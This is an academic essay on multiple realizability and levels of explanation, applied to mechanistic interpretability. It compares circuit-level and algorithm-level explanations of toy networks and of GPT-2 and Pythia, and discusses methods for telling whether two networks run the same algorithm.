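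Sober draws a more general asymmetry from such cases. Given a complete physical description of a system at one time, learning its higher-level properties does not change the probability of any later event, but given only its higher-level properties, learning how they are realized usually does. He derives this from the assumption that lower-level properties determine higher-level ones, which defenders of multiple realization generally accept. For a network, the assumption is hard to deny. Someone who knows every weight and the input can compute the output, and learning that the network runs the equality algorithm would not improve her prediction, though it might save her effort.

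The case for circuits does not make them the only proper level of explanation. Sober rejects both the claim that lower-level explanations are always better and the claim that they are always worse. He suggests that an ideally complete explanation might contain the higher-level and lower-level stories and an account of how they connect.

Sober responds similarly to Fodor's argument that lower-level laws joined by "or" cannot explain a higher-level law. He finds the higher-level law no longer puzzling once he reads how it is derived from the lower-level laws. He suspects that some people have confused explaining a pattern with describing one. The phrase "pineapple or prime number" does not identify what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, and a list of circuits likewise does not identify what the networks share. On this account, we may need the algorithm to state the pattern, but the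 circuits can still explain why each network fits it.

### Kim's dilemma

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that multiple realization counts against the higher level. His main example is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If we had examined millions of samples of jade and all were green, we would expect the next to be green too. But if we then discovered that every sample had been jadeite, we would have no evidence about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" is two generalizations, and the samples support only one of them. "Jade" is therefore not projectible, meaning that findings about some samples do not support expectations about the next.

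*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996), a reply to Kim, gives a medical example of what goes wrong when a property joins unlike things. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has the property "arthritis or lupus". If that property were projectible, we would have strong evidence that ibuprofen helps everybody with arthritis or lupus, and therefore that it helps people with lupus, though none of them were studied. An "or" causes no trouble when the things it joins are alike in the ways that matter. Every emerald is either African or non-African, and we can project from one sort to the other because they are alike in those ways.

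If one physical state realizes pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, then it is a law of nature that something is in pain exactly when it is in one of the three states. Defenders of multiple realization say that a disjunction of such different states cannot be a scientific kind. Kim asks why pain should be a scientific kind either, since the two always occur together. For example, if sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, they do so because of how human brains work. Martians have different brains, so we have no reason to expect the same of them.

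Block poses a dilemma. If the disjunction of pain's realizers is a kind, then Fodor's objection to reduction fails, because the reduction connects one kind with another. If the disjunction is not a kind, then neither is pain, and there is no general science of pain. Rosenberg attributes a related version to Shapiro and rejects it. That version depends on whether the realizers share a causal feature that makes each of them a realizer. If they do, the higher-level state is reducible.

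Kim thinks that pain is not a kind. He argues that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the state that realizes it, since otherwise new powers would appear from nowhere at the higher level. Science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, so pains with different realizers belong to different kinds. This leaves a set of local reductions, one for each species or type of structure. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Ruth Millikan similarly holds that if psychological terms name multiply realized functional properties, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are necessarily different sciences.

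We can build a case like jade from the toy networks. Suppose a researcher tests a thousand networks that run the equality algorithm on inputs of 0 and 1. She gives them all 81 inputs that use 0, 1 and 2, and every network gets all 81 right. She concludes that networks running this algorithm can cope with 2s. But all thousand turn out to be subtracting networks, and the next one she tests is an adding network, which gets only 45 right. Her evidence supported a conclusion about subtracting networks, but not about other circuits that run the same algorithm.

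Kim considers the possibility that humans differ so much that pain has a different realizer in each person. He doubts that they do, but says that it would not change his view. Each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own neurobiology, and only the point of looking for general results would disappear. He says human psychology is possible as a science because humans happen to be similar enough. If every seed produced a different circuit, Kim's reasoning would imply that each network's behaviour was explained by its own circuit, and that there would be little for a general science of such networks to discover. Studies of universality would show how widely an explanation applies, but would have no bearing on what explains a particular network.

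### Replies to Kim

Fodor answered Kim in a 1997 paper, in the same volume as Block's. As Block reports it, Fodor distinguishes closed disjunctions from open ones. The disjunction for jade is closed, because nothing except jadeite and nephrite could be jade. The one for pain is open, because there could be silicon pains even if there are none now. Fodor thinks Kim's comparison with jade ignores this difference. Block replies that the difference helps Kim, since we have even less reason to project across a list that could include anything. The reply seems right for networks too. If the equality algorithm could run on indefinitely many further circuits, most of which nobody has seen, that gives us no reason to expect those circuits to behave like the ones we have tested.

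In the version of the paper that Sober cites, Fodor adds an argument about evidence. He compares the claim that anything with one of the realizers has Q to a second claim, that the realizers are ways of having P and anything with P has Q. The second claim is stronger, and Fodor thinks good inductive practice prefers the strongest claim the evidence allows. Sober objects that the claims do not compete, and that one can always make a hypothesis stronger by adding something irrelevant. He adds that even if we should accept the stronger claim, the lower-level theory might still explain why P leads to Q.

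Fodor also asked why, if physics is complete, there is anything except physics. Loewer, in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, says Fodor wavers between a claim about what we can know and a claim about how the world is made, and calls the second immensely implausible. The second claim is hard to defend for a network, because we can follow the arithmetic from input to output. Any autonomy the algorithm has must be compatible with that.

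McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, objects to a step in Kim's reasoning. Two pains with different realizers differ in their complete causal powers, so some way of sorting things separates them, but it does not follow that every legitimate way must. A kind can rest on a more abstract description of what its members do, as when astronomers group orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement and ignore their chemistry. McClamrock considers jade a poor model for the sciences because jadeite and nephrite probably have nothing of interest in common, whereas the members of many higher-level kinds have plenty.

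In his best example, a variable in a program running on a single computer may move from one memory address to another, or from memory to disk, and may be compressed at one moment and not at the next. These states need not share any physical property that the states holding other variables lack. Yet programmers successfully group them together because of the part they play in the program. Conversely, the same machine operation may set a carry digit at one time and add a letter to a line of text at another, so knowing the operation does not tell us what it is doing in the program. This is a difficulty for the circuit view as well, because even an account that names the parts must also describe their roles, which requires higher-level terms.

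Block concedes more to Kim and tries to work out how much of the higher level can be kept. He begins with the Disney Principle, that teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but in reality the laws of nature limit what can do these things. Those limits apply to every thinker, so thinkers may be more alike than "multiply realizable" suggests. Forces such as natural selection, learning and conscious design also push things with different origins towards the same function. Eyes that evolved separately must all get light to a sensitive surface while preserving the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough to do this.

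Block sorts the properties of a higher-level state into two groups. Some come from selection, learning or design working within the limits set by nature, and we can expect these in new cases. He cites Roger Shepard's finding that the probability of generalizing from one stimulus to another drops roughly exponentially with their distance in a psychological space. Shepard found this in pigeons judging colours and in people judging Morse code, and argued that a good engineer would build it into any creature with certain needs. Other properties are quirks of the physical system that realizes the state. Some pilots in unpressurized aircraft in the Second World War felt pain traceable to old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Evolution is unlikely to have selected for that, so we should not expect it in a Martian.

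On Block's account, whether pain is a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which properties we want to project from one case to others. The same holds for "runs the equality algorithm". If overwriting the first check changes the answer in the subtracting network, we can expect the matching intervention to change the answer in the adding network, at least on binary inputs. But we can't assume that both networks will survive rounding or handle inputs of 2 if one does, because these abilities depend on the circuit.

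### Whether training plays the part of selection

Block's reply works for networks only if something pushes them towards the same algorithm. The obvious candidate is training on a common task, which, like natural selection, acts mainly on whether the system does its job.

That pressure only weakly constrains a network's internal workings. In the toy task, rewarding right answers can't favour the equality checks over the even-number test, because both are always right. Training may also penalise large weights, and it reaches some solutions more easily than others, which would favour particular algorithms. For modular addition, researchers have mathematical results on why training converges. But Block warns that selection and design on their own produce fairly superficial similarities. Deeper similarities come from combining them with limits on what can be built.

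For networks, an important limit is the architecture. If networks that differ only in their seed run the same algorithm, this may be because their shared architecture leaves them few alternatives. Similar limits may also make their circuits alike. We could then apply findings about one circuit to another, and would have no special reason to explain the networks by their algorithms. Agreement between networks of different architectures is better evidence for Block's reply, because their circuits have less in common.

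Block also expects limits to matter more for complex functions, since there are far more ways to build a pen than a computer. If this holds for networks, those trained on small tasks could vary more than large language models do. This is only a conjecture, and large models have many more parts, which gives them more ways to differ.

Even strong convergence between networks would not by itself show that their shared algorithm causes their behaviour. Pens tend to have a point at one end and ink that flows from it, so we can predict that an unexamined pen will have both. Block doubts that this makes being a pen a cause of anything. Similarly, training might produce the same set of behaviours in every network that runs an algorithm, even if the algorithm doesn't cause them. The evidence that it does cause them comes from intervening on the algorithm's variables, which is done in particular circuits.

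### Canonical neural computations

Neuroscientists face the same issue in brains. Some operations, known as canonical neural computations, seem to recur in many brain areas. The usual example is normalization, in which a circuit divides each neuron's input by the combined input to a larger group of neurons. In a simple version,

response = D / (c + S),

where D is the neuron's own input, S is the group's total and c is a constant. If c is 10, D is 10 and S is 30, the response is 0.25. If we double every input in the group, the response rises only to 20/70, or about 0.29. The neuron therefore signals how strong its input is relative to its neighbours' and is fairly insensitive to the overall strength of the stimulus.

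Different circuits can perform the division involved in normalization. Some writers have concluded that explaining a neural response by citing normalization is a distinctive kind of explanation, and that a model of the underlying mechanism would add little. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* argues that this conclusion rests on confusions about the scope of mechanistic explanation and about what multiple realizability implies, and that these computational explanations are mechanistic too.

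Suppose one brain area normalizes by inhibiting its neurons, and another by depleting the signalling chemicals at their connections. The normalization equation predicts how both areas respond when the stimulus gets stronger. We could not predict from the equation alone that a drug that blocks inhibition would stop normalization only in the first area. Nor does the equation explain why either area obeys it. To explain how an area comes to normalize, we need that area's own mechanism. But this does not show that every use of the equation needs a mechanism behind it. Knowing that a neuron's inputs are being normalized may be enough for someone who only wants to know why its response levels off as the stimulus strengthens.

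### Learning from the implementation

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, bring the dispute back to artificial networks, which they regard as the most plausible man-made realizations of human cognitive abilities so far. They separate two claims that are often made together: ontological autonomy, the claim that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state, and methodological autonomy, the claim that one can and must study the mind without studying its implementation. They accept that multiple realizability supports the first, given some plausible premises, but deny that it supports the second.

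They compare the scientist to someone who watches people play chess without knowing the rules. Chess can be played with wooden pieces, with coconuts or on a computer, and a piece counts as a pawn because of how it may move. The observer should still notice that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, because this suggests that they move in the same way. The clue is useful where it exists, even though coconuts might not offer it. The shape of the pieces seems irrelevant to chess players only because they already know the rules.

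McGrath and Russin apply the point to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks might at best be "mere" implementations of the symbolic systems psychologists had already described, so psychologists would learn nothing from them. McGrath and Russin answer that nobody has specified those systems completely. A network that implements something like grammatical structure may do so in a way that shows the theory needs revising. They also use the point against William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who reasoned in 1999 that since neuroscience has plainly helped psychology, mental states are not multiply realized. That does not follow either, because studying one realization can be informative even if there are many others.

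Interpretability researchers cannot tell from a network's answers alone whether it is checking for equality or counting ones. A pair of neurons that are both inactive exactly when x₁ equals x₂ is strong evidence that the network checks for equality, and researchers can test this by intervening on those neurons. So someone who thinks the algorithm explains the network's behaviour still has to study the circuit to find out what the algorithm is.

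This supports the circuit view less than its proponents would like. Once the observer has worked out the rules, she can explain why a player's pawns control the centre without mentioning their shape, and McGrath and Russin agree that abstract psychological descriptions have explanatory value because they leave such details out. But they also raise the more radical possibility that human abilities may be too complex for any compact theory to capture. The history of AI suggests that systems built on researchers' theories of thinking tend to perform worse than systems that learn their own solutions from more data and computing power. McGrath and Russin leave the question open, noting that an idealized theory might still be the more useful explanation even if nobody could build a working system from it.

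## The case for choosing the level by what is to be explained

A patient with lung cancer may want to know what caused her tumour, while a health minister may want to know why so many people get lung cancer. Naming one ingredient of cigarette smoke might be a good answer to the patient's question but a poor one to the minister's. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, argues that Sober's dispute with Putnam and Fodor mixes up two questions of this kind. Sober asks about a token (one person's illness), whereas Putnam and Fodor ask about a type (the illness wherever it occurs).

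Ross has good evidence for this reading of Fodor, who accepted that every token psychological event is physical. Multiple realization is also a difference between cases, so it cannot appear in a single case. Putnam is harder to interpret because his example seems to concern one peg. Ross points to his remark that we want to generalize to other rigid objects, because no second peg will ever have exactly the same molecules. But that remark doesn't explain the footnote that Sober found curious. The footnote involves only one kind of realizer, so Putnam cannot have objected there that the lower-level account covers too few cases. Ross therefore strengthens Putnam's generality argument but does little to support his relevance argument.

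### How much a cause controls

Ross shares Woodward's view that a cause is something we could intervene on to change the effect. She uses "causal heterogeneity" for cases where different instances of the same effect have completely different causes. This differs from multiple realization. On her account, a carcinogen realizes the smoking, which happens at the same time, and causes the tumour, which comes later. Different carcinogens can realize smoking, so lung cancer has heterogeneous causes at the level of chemistry.

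The scope of a factor's control is the share of an effect's instances that we could control by intervening on that factor. Take a population of 100 people in which 50 do not smoke, 25 inhale carcinogen A₁ and 25 inhale A₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every smoker gets cancer and nobody else does. Removing A₁ would prevent 25 of the 50 cancers, while ending smoking would prevent them all. Ross connects scope with the proportion of variance explained, which statisticians measure by the squared correlation r². For smoking and cancer r² is 1. For A₁ and cancer it is

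r² = (0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5)² / (0.25 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3.

Sober said that the worst one can hold against lower-level detail is that it explains too much, but in this population A₁ explains too little. A₁ also does poorly by the standard of proportionality, because "A₁ causes lung cancer" wrongly suggests that people who inhale only A₂ are safe.

Ross doubts that a reductionist could cite "A₁ or A₂" instead. Between 75 and 300 gene mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, and scientists rarely explain such a disease by listing them. She also finds it unclear what intervening on a disjunction would involve, though this worry seems weaker, since one could remove both ingredients. Her best objection is that the list does not explain why such different causes have the same effect. Likewise, a list of a hundred neural network circuits would not explain why such different circuits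 have the same effect.

### Where the common cause lies

Ross denies that types always need higher-level explanations, because many diseases have no higher-level factor that corresponds to smoking. The mutations behind retinitis pigmentosa, for example, do not realize such a factor in the way that carcinogens realize smoking. For these diseases, biologists look for a final common pathway, a step through which all the causes act. In retinitis pigmentosa this is the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, and in Parkinson's disease it is the death of neurons that use dopamine.

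A common cause can lie at any level. Different mutations might disrupt the same biochemical product at a low level, kill the same cells at a middle level, or disturb the same brain circuitry or cognitive process at a higher level. Ross concludes that biology supports neither Fodor's claim that the higher-level sciences are autonomous nor the claim that explanations always appeal to lower levels. Biologists cite the level at which they find a cause with broad scope and a proportional fit.

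The same goes for networks. If every seed produced the subtracting circuit, the neurons h₁ and h₂ together would control the answers of every network, and a circuit would be the common cause. If some seeds produced the adding circuit, the common cause would instead be the variable b₁, the result of the first check. It resembles a final common pathway, since subtracting and adding both lead to a state that holds this result and controls the answer. We can cite b₁ without first deciding whether the two whole procedures count as one algorithm.

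### Four explananda

One thing to explain is a single network's answer to one input, such as the subtracting network's answer of 0 to 1, 0, 1, 1. Both h₁ and b₁ made a difference to that answer, and facts about other networks are irrelevant to both claims. Ross thinks generality matters less for single occurrences, which is why Sober's argument is strongest here. Proportionality still slightly favours b₁, since the network would have given the same answer with h₂ active instead of h₁. But if Woodward is right about excess detail, the claim about h₁ is true and only omits the fact that h₂ would have led to the same answer.

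Now suppose we want to explain the subtracting network's answers to all 16 binary inputs. Switching b₁ to its other value changes the answer on every input, while switching h₁ between 0 and 1 changes it on 12. On the other four, h₂ is already active, and turning on h₁ as well puts the pair into a state that no input produces. So h₁ alone has a narrower scope than b₁ even within its own network. An account that cites both h₁ and h₂ has the same scope as b₁, because the two neurons together encode b₁ in this network.

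For a task this small, the circuit and the algorithm control the same answers, and the algorithm is just shorter to state. Geiger and colleagues similarly say that if we wanted to explain one precisely defined mapping from inputs to outputs, in one artefact at one time, it would be hard to demand more than a causal abstraction. But they think we are almost never in that position, because we see only a sample of what a system does, we may want to know how it will respond to further training, and most tasks have no complete list of inputs. We therefore want an account that predicts new cases, including the network's answers to unfamiliar inputs.

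Suppose instead that we want to explain behaviour shared by many seeds, and that we train 100 networks and get 50 of each kind. A claim about h₁ and h₂ then covers half as many networks as a claim about b₁. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of how networks develop in training, point out that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds is implicitly treating the details of each seed as noise. They mention findings that the neurons taking part in a mechanism fluctuate while the high-level mechanism stays consistent. If so, they say, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the wrong level. They are right if we want to explain what the networks have in common, but it doesn't follow that neuron 347 played no part in the network where someone found it.

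This explanandum needs a contrast. Smoking explains variation in lung cancer because some people smoke and some do not. If all 100 networks get every answer right, their success does not vary, so without a contrast the algorithm has nothing to account for. We might ask why changing one member of the first pair changes the answer in all 100 networks, and then the difference-maker is b₁. Or we might ask why these networks succeed when some others fail. Running the equality algorithm is then too specific a cause, like the scarlet of Sophie's triangle, because networks that count the ones also succeed. So the shared algorithm explains how the networks' answers depend on their inputs, but only partly explains why they do well.

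Finally, we can ask why training yields the behaviour at all. Biderman and colleagues distinguish this from asking why a model produced a particular output on a particular input. The algorithm cannot fully answer the question about development, because training produced the algorithm too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms networks have learned, and that much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form.

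The cause of a network's behavior may lie in its training data. Suppose that x₃ equals x₄ in every training example. The right answer is then always b₁, and a network could fit the data perfectly without comparing x₃ with x₄. If we asked why networks trained this way fail when x₃ and x₄ differ, the difference-maker would be the lack of such examples in training. Biderman and colleagues cite a real case in which Qin and colleagues trained language models on text of varying syntactic complexity. The composition of the text determined whether the models learned hierarchical rules or shortcuts based on the surface of the sentence.

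A network's internal structure can still be one of the causes of what it learns later in training. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax before their grammar improves. By changing when this representation appeared, they confirmed that it brought on the improvement. The representation therefore explains a later step in learning, but something about the data and the training procedure has to explain why the representation arose.

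The distinction between tokens and types applies to training too. Data attribution researchers look for the training examples most responsible for a model's behaviour. Some methods in effect reshuffle the data and retrain, which shows how much an example matters across training runs. Others hold the actual run fixed and measure how much each example affected that particular model. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so a late example might matter a great deal to this model and little to others trained on the same data. Biderman and colleagues say that this research often confuses these two kinds of influence.

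### The individual model as the object

Some accounts of interpretability start from a single network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as seeking explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. An ontic explanation refers to real entities rather than convenient idealizations, and a causal-mechanistic one follows the process step by step without gaps.

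Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "model-level" to distinguish the model from the system around it, which may include tools, several models, or a method for choosing words from the model's probabilities. The term rules out explaining a chatbot by reading the reasoning it writes down, but does not by itself exclude an explanation that covers many networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea of explanatory faithfulness ties an explanation to an individual network. An explanation E is faithful to a model M, over some distribution of inputs D, to the extent that the intermediate activations E gives for each layer match those of M. Matching the final outputs isn't enough. For example, an explanation of the subtracting network that gives (1, 0) for the first two hidden units when the first pair is 1, 0 fails for the adding network, where those units are (0, 0). To use the equality algorithm as an explanation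 in this sense, we would have to specify how each network's activations encode b₁, which would give us two explanations that share an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class faithfulness as a property at the algorithmic level, so their view isn't simply the circuit view. They ask for an algorithm together with its location in one model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability also leaves out some answers to the question about training. Their example of a non-ontic explanation, which the definition excludes, is the work of Varma and colleagues, who explain an aspect of learning by a hypothesized measure of how efficient a network's circuits are. Such an account might explain why training favours one circuit over another. The definition only marks the boundary of a field, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard work outside it as useless.

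*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) begins with how to divide a network into parts. Researchers often hope to find the one correct division, which some of them describe as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues think the philosophy of science gives researchers reason to drop this hope. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and a simple activity at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at a lower level, in the opening and closing of ion channels. No level is uniquely the mechanism. Which one matters depends largely on the researcher's aim, and she should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps her understand, predict and intervene.

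Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Williams and colleagues that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purposes. Someone who wants a rough way of steering a model can accept a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network contains a single idealized explanation of its own behaviour, to which researchers' accounts can be more or less faithful, whereas Williams and colleagues see several partial descriptions, none of them privileged.

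Ross is stricter about purposes than either paper. She lets our interests determine what is to be explained, but not the level of the explanation. On her view, a researcher can choose to ask what networks trained from a hundred seeds have in common, but can't also choose a neuron as the answer. Many differences of purpose are differences in what is to be explained. For example, a guarantee concerns a network's behaviour on every permitted input, while rough steering concerns its behaviour on most of them. But two people may ask exactly the same question and need different explanations because they know different things or find different things easy to follow.

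### Whether the explanandum is a matter of taste

Sober thought that how much detail to include was partly a matter of taste. If the level depends on what is to be explained, and researchers may choose to explain whatever they like, taste seems to enter through that choice instead. A defender of circuits can ask about one network while a defender of algorithms asks about many, and both will be right because they are answering different questions.

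Ross answers that once we have picked a type of outcome, it is an objective matter whether a cause has broad control over it and fits it proportionally. The toy networks show why this is the best reply available. A researcher is free to care only about the first two hidden units. But if she claims that equal activations in those units mean a matching pair in all 100 networks, she is wrong about 50 of them, whatever her interests, because in the adding networks equal activations mean that the pair differs. People choose their questions in other fields too, and a doctor's choice of which disease to study doesn't affect what causes it.

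The reply works only if what is to be explained is specific enough, partly because scope depends on the population. A₁ explained a third of the variation in cancer when it was in half the smokers' cigarettes. If 45 of the 50 smokers inhaled A₁ and only five inhaled A₂, A₁ would explain about 82 per cent, although the chemistry would be the same. Similarly, the scope of h₁ and h₂ grows with the share of seeds that produce the subtracting circuit, so we have to say which architectures, data and seeds we mean. Researchers often leave this out. Biderman and colleagues complain that in most work in their field, researchers study models trained mainly on English and then draw conclusions about "language models".

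Scope also favours causes immediately before the effect. In all 100 networks the value of y fixes the answer, so y has complete control and carries little excess detail, yet "it answered 1 because y was 0" explains almost nothing. Ross describes broad scope as one of many criteria for a good explanation and does not rank them. Taste therefore keeps some of the role Sober gives it. It doesn't determine whether a factor makes a difference, but it may determine which of several difference-makers we cite. Asking a fuller question leaves less to taste. If we ask how the inputs lead to the answer, citing y is not enough, because it leaves out the steps in between.

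The view also doesn't determine what is most worth explaining, though Biderman and colleagues do offer a ranking. They grant that an account of why a finished model produced some output is useful to companies, but they call the question "fundamentally limited" as science, partly because an account of the training process applies to any model that process produces. Their ranking reflects the same preference for generality as Putnam's, and a team that has to repair one model already in use has no reason to share that preference.

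A harder problem is that the difference-making facts may not single out one explanation. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), more than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour, and more than one algorithm could stand in the required causal relation to the same network. Ross can still say that the effect of each intervention doesn't depend on what anyone finds interesting. But if two algorithms predict those effects correctly, we can't choose between them by specifying what is to be explained.

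## How to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm on different circuits

The argument for the algorithm level needs two networks that run the same algorithm on different circuits. But we can make any two networks that solve the same task meet this requirement by describing their algorithms loosely enough that they match and their circuits in enough detail that they differ.

### Matching the grain

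Bechtel and Mundale (1999) argue in *Multiple realizability revisited* that philosophers of mind find multiple realization because they describe psychological states coarsely and brain states finely. Suppose we say that a person and an octopus are both hungry but have different brain states. We have described hunger coarsely, as whatever makes an animal look for food, and the brains finely. If we described hunger as finely as the brains, we would notice that people and octopuses look for food in very different ways, and might stop saying that they share a state. If we instead described the brains as coarsely as hunger, we might find that they are alike.

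Bechtel and Mundale support the charge by pointing out that neuroscientists map brain areas largely by psychological measures and by comparing species. If a region in a monkey and a region in a human count as the same area partly because they do the same job, we should not expect to find the same job done by different areas. *Testing Multiple Readability*, a reply, objects that this is the wrong sort of evidence, because only similarities that evolved separately, rather than being inherited from a common ancestor, can tell us whether a function could have other realizers. Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, also denies that brain mapping undermines multiple realization.

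Both points apply to networks. Two chatbots fine-tuned from the same base model will share circuits because they started from the same weights, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether the algorithm could run on different circuits. Networks trained from different random seeds are a better test because each learned its solution independently.

How finely we sort circuits into types matters just as much. A researcher can identify an attention head by its position, such as the sixth head in the ninth layer, or by its role, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and swapping two of them doesn't change what the network computes. Nearly every seed will yield a different circuit if we go by position, but the same networks might all have one circuit if we go by role, and what looked like weak universality would become the strong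 kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the usual definition of multiple realizability, which leaves open how to sort the realizers into types.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, whom the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists with Bechtel and Mundale among those who doubt that multiple realizability is as widespread as philosophers assumed, tried to close this gap. Their *Multiple Realization Book* (2016) sets four conditions for a genuine case. In terms of networks, they come to this:

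1. The two networks belong to the same kind when we classify them by algorithm.
2. They belong to different kinds when we classify them by circuit.
3. The features that put them in different circuit kinds are among the features that make each of them run the algorithm.
4. The difference between the circuits is more than the lower-level side of a difference between the algorithms.

The third condition excludes irrelevant differences. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour pull corks in the same way, but one that uses a lever works differently from one that uses a pair of toothed wings. In a network, an idle neuron is an irrelevant difference, like colour, and so is a change of scale. If we double the incoming weights of h₁ in the subtracting network and halve its outgoing weights, its activation doubles and every later activation stays the same. The weights attached to that neuron have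 changed, but the network still does the same thing in the same way.

The fourth condition is harder to meet, and our own toy pair does not clearly meet it. The subtracting and adding networks share an algorithm only if we treat the equality check as a single step. Their procedures differ within that step, which is why their circuits differ. Bechtel and Mundale could say that the networks have the same algorithm and much the same circuit at a coarse grain (two neurons for each pair, then a comparison), but different algorithms and different circuits at a fine grain. On this view, we got multiple realization only by describing the algorithm coarsely and the circuits finely.

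A third network makes a cleaner case. Suppose its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Then

k₁ = (x₁ − x₂)², k₂ = (x₃ − x₄)², y = (k₁ − k₂)²,

and y is 0 exactly when the right answer is 1. This network subtracts one member of the pair from the other and discards the sign, as the subtracting network does, but one squaring neuron does the work of two ReLU neurons. The algorithms now match down to the subtraction, and the parts that discard the sign are different. Somebody could still insist that squaring and rectifying twice are different algorithms for discarding a sign. No formula settles how far down to go, but whatever grain a researcher chooses for the algorithms, she has to stick to it when she looks at the circuits.

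### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Reverse-engineering two networks can show that they share an algorithm, but it is slow, and researchers who describe each network in their own words may mix levels of detail without noticing. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to avoid this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a fixed level of detail, and its implementations as the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For example, checking whether each pair is equal and checking whether each pair is unequal are equivalent first steps in our task, because relabelling the values turns either description into the other.

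Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm. Their procedure, Congruity, samples some instead, and it never needs to know what the algorithm is.

1. In each of the two networks, find the parts that make no difference to the task, and alter them to produce variants. Since the altered parts did not matter, a variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Run the variants on inputs from the task and record their internal activations.
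3. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one into those of another, in both directions. Score 1 if the two siblings are at least as close to each other as the first is to the outsider, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed, and repeat the whole for n rounds.

If s is the total score, then

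Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Suppose there are 100 rounds, which give 200 comparisons. If siblings are closer every time, s is 200 and Congruity is 0, because we can always tell the two networks apart. If siblings are closer in half the comparisons, s is 100 and Congruity is 1, because we can't tell the outsider from a sibling. If siblings are closer in 150 comparisons, s is 150 and Congruity is 0.5.

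This method would give the first layers of the subtracting and adding networks a Congruity of 0, although both layers carry b₁. Every neuron in those layers matters, so siblings would have identical first layers. No transformation, linear or otherwise, turns one network's first layer into the other's, because each gives identical activations to two pairs that the other distinguishes. Siblings would therefore always be closer to each other than to the other network. Sun and Toneva accept that the level of comparison depends entirely on which alterations we use to make the variants. We could get a higher score by allowing an alteration that replaces one sort of equality check with the other, but then we would have decided beforehand that the two sorts are the same.

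Testing whether the score tracks real algorithms requires networks whose algorithms are already known. The researchers therefore wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that even and odd numbers alternate, which works because two equal numbers would end up side by side and break the pattern. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

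Sun and Toneva wrote each algorithm in a programming language that compiles into transformers. For each algorithm, they then trained 100 networks to respond to interventions as the compiled network did. These networks had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks built to run the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a duplicate-finding one.

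The score of 0.01 is good evidence that the procedure can tell algorithms apart in networks that differ greatly in size but behave almost identically. The 0.43 suggests that it also detects partial agreement, since the sorting algorithms share their first step but differ in the check that follows. But a middling score is hard to interpret on its own. In another experiment, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, scored 0.48 when its ordinary next-word prediction was compared with its naming of parts of speech. Those are different tasks, so the score is unlikely to mean that the model runs half the same algorithm on both.

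Sun and Toneva also prove a limit on how far the algorithms can differ when the activations are similar. Simplified, it says

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + e,

where d is the distance between the two networks' representations and e collects approximation errors and any difference in the networks' outputs. The terms κ₁ and κ₂ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation are spread, as the distance between the two that are furthest apart. If the spread is small, similar activations guarantee similar algorithms. If it is large, the inequality guarantees very little. An algorithm that runs on very different circuits is one with a large spread, so the guarantee is weakest in just the cases that Putnam's argument relies on.

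### GPT-2 and Pythia on one task

The procedure has also been useful on pretrained language models. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for this task and that the Pythia family of models uses another. Sun and Toneva took models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters and made ten variants of each. To make a variant, they replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads would have had if the two names in the sentence were swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

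Average Congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. On this measure, Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters run the same algorithm for the task, so a researcher could study the small one and apply the result to the large one. However, Pythia-160m was unexpectedly close to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410m to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but they suggest that the heads that copy the name to the output may be similar.

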